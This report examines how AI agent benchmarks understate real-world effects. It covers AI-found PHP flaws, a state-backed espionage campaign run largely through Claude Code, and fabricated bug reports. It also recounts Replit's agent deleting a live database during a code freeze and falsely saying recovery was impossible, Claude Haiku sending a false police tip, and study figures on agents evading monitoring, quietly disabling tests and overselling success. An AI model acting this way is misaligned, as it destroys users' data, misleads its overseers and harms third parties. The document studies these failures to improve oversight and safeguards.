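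### Two critical flaws in PHP

On October 21, 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by nearly 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Either could have let an attacker take over a web server without a password, according to *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026). Governments from the United States to Japan issued warnings, and some sites, including parts of Wikipedia, went offline until they installed the fixes.

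The security company Calif had found the first flaw in August using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in an audit that OpenAI paid for. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google's security team Wiz found the flaws independently weeks later, using GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and a tool of its own. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* confirms that Wiz reported both flaws. The second discovery makes it less likely that Calif was just lucky, and suggests that an attacker with similar models could have found the flaws too.

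This is the best evidence here that output-based measures understate effects. An average score gives the same weight to a run that finds a flaw in millions of websites as to one that solves a practice puzzle. Suppose each run of an audit had a 1% chance of finding such a flaw. The agent would look nearly useless on a benchmark, but 300 independent runs would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one flaw. At AISI's average of $10 per run, they would cost $3,000.

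It is less clear how much credit the models deserve. Sabin writes that the flaws had been in PHP for decades, but Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* refers to a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers before the researchers turned it into working attacks in two weeks. Both accounts could be right if developers had noticed an old flaw two years earlier without realizing how dangerous it was. In that case, the researchers' main achievement with that bug was proving that it was dangerous.

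Calif used only generally available models and no special tools, but it considers its own knowledge of PHP's history more important than the model. Calif sells expertise and OpenAI sells models, so each has a reason to emphasize its own contribution. Only an audit by the same experts without a model could separate the two.

### An espionage campaign

An agent had already taken part in real break-ins a year earlier. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes attackers who misused Claude. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that they targeted about 30 organizations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and used Claude Code for 80% to 90% of the work. *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025) reports that they got into a small number of the organizations.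 Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

Test results from that period gave little sign of this. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could solve security puzzles with 80% reliability only if they took an expert no more than about 16 minutes. That estimate used the 2.5-million-token limit and required reliability, but spies can use more tokens and don't need to succeed every time. A spy agency may be satisfied with breaking into a few of 30 targets, even though that would be a poor benchmark result.

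The 80% to 90% figure is the agent's share of the work, not a measure of how well it would have done alone. The rest may have included the decisions that made the campaign succeed, such as which organizations to attack. The account comes from the company that makes Claude, and outsiders can't check it against the full logs.

The campaign's targets had real defenses, whereas AISI's practice networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alert. The agent also starts with access already gained. AISI therefore says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The attackers in 2025 used a weaker model and failed against most of their targets, so a score from an undefended network may overstate the danger to a well-protected company. AISI is adding active defenses to its networks.

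The cheating that AISI found in its security tests can also inflate scores, because an agent that reaches the flag by a shortcut hasn't shown the skill the puzzle is meant to test.

### Reports that maintainers have to check

Judging an agent by its output can badly overstate what it has done when the output is a report of a flaw. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. His *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) describes a polite, confident report about a dangerous function. Someone grading only the text might have passed it, even though the function didn't exist, the reported crash had never happened, and the evidence was made up.

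Such reports led Stenberg to stop paying rewards for flaws on February 1, 2026. Google made a similar decision for its own open-source software on October 1, blaming a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). A Linux Foundation survey found that poor AI submissions affect large projects most and that their maintainers rank burnout as their top concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*).

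Curl then kept receiving large numbers of reports, but most were now technically accurate. This made more work for the maintainers, because a good report takes longer to assess than an obvious fake. Stenberg estimates hours to days for each one. Several people often run the same tools and report the same problem. The models are also better at finding bugs than at judging whether they threaten security, so many accurate reports describe bugs that no attacker could use.

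Payment may explain why Google's experience differed from curl's. Google was still paying for reports when the invalid ones accumulated, which may have encouraged people to submit whatever a model produced, while curl's reports improved after it had stopped paying. Neither case shows how often a careful team using a good model is right.

OpenAI tries to spare maintainers this work by paying security engineers to review each finding first, as its *Patch the Planet* (2026) explains. The project found hundreds of bugs in its first week, and Trail of Bits had turned some of them into 64 proposed code changes and 51 public reports across 19 software projects. Many others were still in private disclosure, so these numbers don't give a false-alarm rate.

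Checking the findings of an AI scan can cost far more than the scan itself. Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security, a company that sells security software. An AI scan of a program with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour per finding, engineers would need 1,780 hours to review them, which would cost about $128,000, not including the cost of fixing any flaws.

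## A deleted database and a false police tip

A false bug report wastes a maintainer's time but doesn't change the software. In two other incidents, agents changed live systems before anyone checked what they were doing. In July 2025, a programming agent deleted a company's live database after its user told it to make no changes. A year later, an agent practicing on web pages sent an invented murder tip to a police site. The damage was small both times because the database had a backup and nobody forwarded the tip to the police.

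### The Replit deletion

Replit is an online service where people build software by telling an AI agent what they want, a method known as vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, used it to build an app around a database of business contacts. He spent more than $600 in a few days, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*.

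| Date (2025) | Stage | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 12 | Background | Lemkin blogged about his trial of Replit |
| By July 17 | Instruction | He declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission |
| July 17 | Action | The agent deleted the production database, which held the app's real data |
| Afterward | Report | The agent admitted the deletion and said that nobody could reverse it |
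| July 18 | Disclosure | Lemkin described the deletion on X |
| By July 23 | Response | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, had responded publicly |

Lemkin wrote on July 18 that the deletion had come at the end of the previous day's work, though some articles date it to July 18. Dhaka Stream reports that the lost records covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

The agent had orders not to change code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). SFist (2025) adds that it had directions to show every proposed change before making it. In the screenshots Lemkin published, the agent acknowledged these directions, called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked".

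The agent's admission was accurate about the deletion, but it is poor evidence of the cause. A model asked to explain a mistake generates a plausible explanation, much as it generates any other text, and a person might also say they "panicked" after a similar mistake. To find the cause, an engineer would need a record of the agent's actions and the information it had up to the deletion, including what it could see about the freeze at that point.

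The agent's claim about recovery was false. The Stack notes that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that returns a project to an earlier checkpoint and reverses database changes. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent at first. Masad then said that Replit had backups and could restore a whole project with one click, and *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* confirms that the company recovered the data. The false report would have done more harm than the deletion if Lemkin had kept believing it, since he might have abandoned the data or spent weeks collecting it again.

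Other parts of the story are less certain. According to SFist, the agent also made up reports and user data to hide what it had done, but Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze and deletes entire company* says only that it "apparently" attempted a cover-up. Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts. Masad independently confirmed the deletion and acknowledged a problem with agents making changes during a freeze.

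Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. According to Geeks Around Globe, Replit then separated databases and made rollbacks safer. An agent that can reach only a development copy can still ignore a freeze, but it can't destroy the real data. Neither change prevents an agent from giving a user false information about recovery.

### The tip to the Philadelphia police

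In the second incident, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, with no customer involved. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia Police Department collects tips about open homicide cases.

| Date (2026) | Stage | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 18 | Instruction | Invent example tasks for random web pages and perform them |
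| July 18 | Action | The agent filled in and submitted the tip form |
| July 18 | Report | The tip indicated that its sender might have information about a murder listed on the site |
| From July | Review | Anthropic began searching its test transcripts for incidents |
| October 7 | Notification | Anthropic told the police, who found the tip in the site's records |
| October 9 | Disclosure | The police and Anthropic both made the incident public |

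The agent's tip was both a false report and a harmful action. A grader might have given the agent full marks if it checked only whether the agent had completed the form.

The site's records listed the tip as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). The department was unaware of it for 81 days. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police it would publish an account of this and other unintended behavior.

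That account, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), classifies the tip as a sensitive form that Claude should not have submitted. In the other cases, Claude also exceeded intended limits on real websites and servers, some run by US government agencies.

Anthropic explains most of the cases as "persistence", meaning that Claude gets around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. This seems a weaker explanation for the tip, since a public form puts up no barrier. Unclear limits explain it better, because the agent chose its own task and so nobody had decided beforehand whether that form was a suitable place to practice.

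Anthropic thinks it could have avoided some failures by clearly stating the target, the permitted actions and the network limits, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. The company adds that real users give agents vague tasks every day, so better test instructions can't be the only remedy. Clearer instructions probably wouldn't have saved Lemkin's database, because his agent disobeyed an explicit order.

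Anthropic also describes the real-world impact of its cases as minimal, and less severe than several break-ins to outside systems that it had reported earlier. That is a reasonable description of what happened in Philadelphia, but the agent had done everything it could to deliver the tip, and only the handling at the other end kept it from reaching an investigator. A more convincing tip might have taken up a detective's time or directed suspicion at an innocent person. The harm score in the Princeton study grades violations by severity, so anyone applying it here would have to decide whether to count that possible damage or only the actual damage.

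The police said in a statement that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators", and that technology companies must keep their systems from giving false information to law enforcement. They also called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring software reliably catches such behavior. It is also changing its training. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that the new software blocked every case in the report. The software needed to pass that test, but it was an easy one because the engineers already knew the cases. Rijo also notes that Anthropic investigated itself and didn't disclose how many incidents there were or how many transcripts it reviewed, so outsiders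 can't calculate an incident rate.

### Signs of the same pattern in 2026

Replit's agent crossed an explicit limit and then misinformed its user. Zhang's study of real coding sessions, published a year later, looked for both behaviors. It counted a case as severe if the misconduct was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences, such as destructive changes that were hard to reverse or unreviewed code sent straight to production. In some sessions, agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test and then quietly disabled it.

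The rate of about 2% for each behavior comes almost entirely from the public dataset. There, Zhang found severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions and severe overselling of success in 1.8% of 4,788. Among roughly 3,600 sessions at Transluce, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. The two groups may have used different models for different work, so the comparison doesn't show which precautions helped. It does show that a company can't predict how its own agents will behave from a single average rate. The rates also don't measure how often databases were lost.

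Anthropic's tests suggest that newer models are less reckless. On one of them, the finished Claude Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of the time, compared with 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card. The improvement was smaller in a test of destructive behavior in Claude Code, where the testers wrote part of the exchange in advance. Mythos Preview was destructive in 18% to 25% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 40% to 48%.

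According to the same notes, Anthropic's monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions, or single replies. This is far lower than Zhang's figures, but Zhang counted whole sessions, and a rate per reply can make a problem look much smaller than a rate per session. If one reply in 10,000 crossed a limit, and each reply carried the same independent risk, a session of 200 replies would have about a 2% chance of containing at least one violation. That is close to Zhang's 1.9%, but the similarity may be a coincidence because the two studies used different definitions.

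### How closely people supervise agents

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy gives the broadest picture of ordinary use. It found that 73% of tool calls appeared to involve a person and 0.8% looked irreversible. It also found that 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.

The figures for supervision are probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it said no person was involved, but it sometimes said a person was involved when none was. For example, a prompt may contain a user's message only because the agent is moderating it. But a customer may also have staff review an agent's work later, which Anthropic can't see.

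People also supervised less where mistakes are harder to spot. They were involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. It is hard to approve hundreds of steps one by one. Anthropic's own staff intervened less often in Claude Code sessions as the agent improved, from an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Intervening less is a sensible use of people's time, but it means someone is less likely to be watching when a rare error occurs. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) adds that less oversight leaves agents more room to misread what users want.

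Agents do some of the supervising themselves. Claude Code stops to ask a question more often than people interrupt it, and on the most complex tasks it asks more than twice as often as on the simplest. About 11% of its stops were to get approval before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments, and Lemkin's agent didn't stop before deleting his database.

The share of irreversible calls, 0.8%, is also low only when measured per call. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a job of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). They probably cluster in jobs made up mostly of messages and payments, so an average across all agents is a poor guide to the risk of a particular agent.

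Whether an action can be undone also depends on the system around the agent. Replit could restore the deleted database because a copy existed. The police site received the false tip as soon as the agent submitted the form, and deleting the record later could not change that. A classifier given only the tool call may get both cases wrong, treating the deletion as irreversible and the form submission as harmless.

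### Why a few hundred runs can miss the problem

Suppose an agent has a probability q of doing something disastrous in any one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one disaster in n runs is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The table applies this to a benchmark of 300 runs and compares it with a million runs in ordinary use.

| True rate of disasters | Chance that 300 runs include one | Expected number in a million runs |
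|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 10 |

If an agent caused a disaster once in 10,000 runs, the benchmark would usually show a perfect result, while a popular product would cause 100 disasters per million runs. A tester would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. After 300 runs without a disaster, the tester could be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. A single failure is enough to do the damage here, unlike in the search for software flaws, where failed attempts matter little if one succeeds.

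Claude's earlier break-ins show how rare such events can be. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The search found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorized access to outside systems, or about one in 47,000 transcripts. At that rate, a sample of 300 runs would have a 0.6% chance of including one.

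Even that figure depends on the situation. All the incidents occurred in one outside partner's tests, where Claude had been told it was in a simulation but a set-up error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use. A much larger search later found four incidents in total among about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, or one in 120 million. Neither rate would help Lemkin estimate the risk to his database, because most of those runs had no production database and no freeze to break.

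Running a benchmark more times doesn't help if it never creates the dangerous situation. A typical coding test has no live customer data, and a browser test that uses copied sites can't send a tip to a real police department. The grader also has to check for side effects, because resetting the environment before the next run erases the evidence of any it missed.

Testers can get around part of this by creating dangerous situations on purpose, for example by giving an agent a broken tool and write access to realistic-looking data during a freeze on changes. They then need far fewer runs, because each run gives the agent a chance to do damage. But the test only measures how often the agent fails in that situation, so a company still has to estimate how often the situation comes up.

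Agents may also behave differently in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared the two at OpenAI, using long tasks where agents run into warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models studied behaved worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. The usual worry is the opposite, that a model will behave well when it thinks someone is watching.

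Hsu and Arnesen suggest that the models misunderstood what the tests were for. The gap was largest in models that most often stated a wrong purpose. Telling an agent it was in a test didn't significantly change its success rate, but telling it the correct purpose and telling it a false one moved the rate substantially in opposite directions. A model that takes the test for a puzzle about getting past obstacles might treat a warning as something to overcome. A staged test, such as the one behind the 18% to 25% in Anthropic's destructive-behavior results, may therefore exaggerate how often an agent would do the same thing at work, though knowing this doesn't make rare failures in real use easier to find.

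### Limits that don't depend on the agent

Lemkin's freeze was an instruction given in a conversation. The agent could still write to the database, so the freeze worked only as long as the model followed it. If Replit's software had withdrawn the agent's write access when the freeze began, the delete command would have returned an error. De Macedo considers this kind of control a necessary part of a harness.

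The strongest protection is to keep test and live systems apart. An agent building an app can work on a copy of the database filled with invented contacts, and a person or a separate program can move finished changes to the real one. Anthropic applied the same idea to web forms when it suspended live internet access. Separation makes tests somewhat less realistic, and it doesn't help with a customer-service agent whose job is to change real bookings.

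Such an agent needs narrow permissions instead. A booking agent could have a tool that changes one reservation at a time for the customer it is serving, and no tool that deletes records in bulk. A mistake could then spoil one booking but not empty the database. For web forms, a harness could allow submissions only to an approved list of sites. Anthropic's agent could have practiced on any number of random pages, as long as the software prevented anything from leaving the browser.

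These limits get in the way more as the work becomes more varied. A programmer who asks an agent to reorganize a database has to give it broad powers over at least a copy, and a general shopping assistant can't work from a short list of sites. Very tight permissions may also tempt people to give the agent an administrator's password when it gets stuck.

Backups protect against mistakes that the permissions allow. The agent must not be able to delete them, and somebody should practice restoring them before an emergency. Lemkin's case shows that users should also know the backups exist and be able to check without asking the agent. A restore button that displayed the time of the last copy would have immediately contradicted the agent's claim.

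A rollback can also destroy things worth keeping, and it could not have withdrawn the tip to the police. According to documentation quoted by The Stack, Replit's rollback discards all later changes, including the user's own edits and the agent's conversation. If that conversation is the only full record of the mistake, restoring the data could remove the evidence of how it was lost, so an engineer should save the trajectory elsewhere before rolling back.

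An action like that one can be stopped only before the agent takes it. *When the Agent Asks Forgiveness Instead of Permission* (2026) argues that users who are asked to confirm every step tire of the prompts within a week and start approving them out of habit. It proposes a limit of, say, two prompts per session. The software that coordinates the agent would use them for irreversible actions and for actions where the agent has low confidence, and would let reversible ones go ahead.

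Saving prompts for irreversible actions is sound advice, and Anthropic also warns that requiring approval for every action creates friction without necessarily making agents safer. Using an agent's confidence to decide when it should ask is more doubtful, because Rabanser and colleagues found that some agents' confidence was barely better than guessing at separating successes from failures. An agent may therefore be sure of an action it should have asked about. A fixed budget of prompts also doesn't suit every job. Two may be plenty for building a web page but far too few for approving 30 invoice payments one by one, where a single prompt listing all the payments would work better.

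The software should also trigger the prompt itself, because Operator's unrequested grocery order shows what can happen when that is left to the model. The prompt needs to describe the effect plainly. "Run this command?" gives little useful information to a user like Lemkin, who had chosen vibe coding to avoid reading code. "Delete 2,402 contact records from the live database?" would have been hard to approve by accident.

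Logs can help people find a mistake sooner, though they can't prevent the first one. The log of the police tip existed from July 18, but the police didn't learn of it until October 7. Anthropic's review began with cybersecurity tests, where it expected the worst incidents, and only later reached tests with deliberate internet access. That order was defensible, but it delayed the review of a routine task that ended with a real form.

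Searching logs on this scale is unreliable. Anthropic's search of 141,000 transcripts relied on an agent to find the relevant ones and missed a set that also had internet access. The fourth break-in, from January 2026, came to light only in August, when staff were collecting transcripts to share with METR. For the larger search, Anthropic first scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million that remained. People could not read that many, so the search depends on one model detecting what another did wrong.

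A simpler alarm would have caught the tip sooner. The harness can detect when the browser sends a form to an outside site and notify a person at that moment, without assessing the form's content. Random practice tasks might set off many such alarms, but each would mean that a real organization had just received something from a machine.
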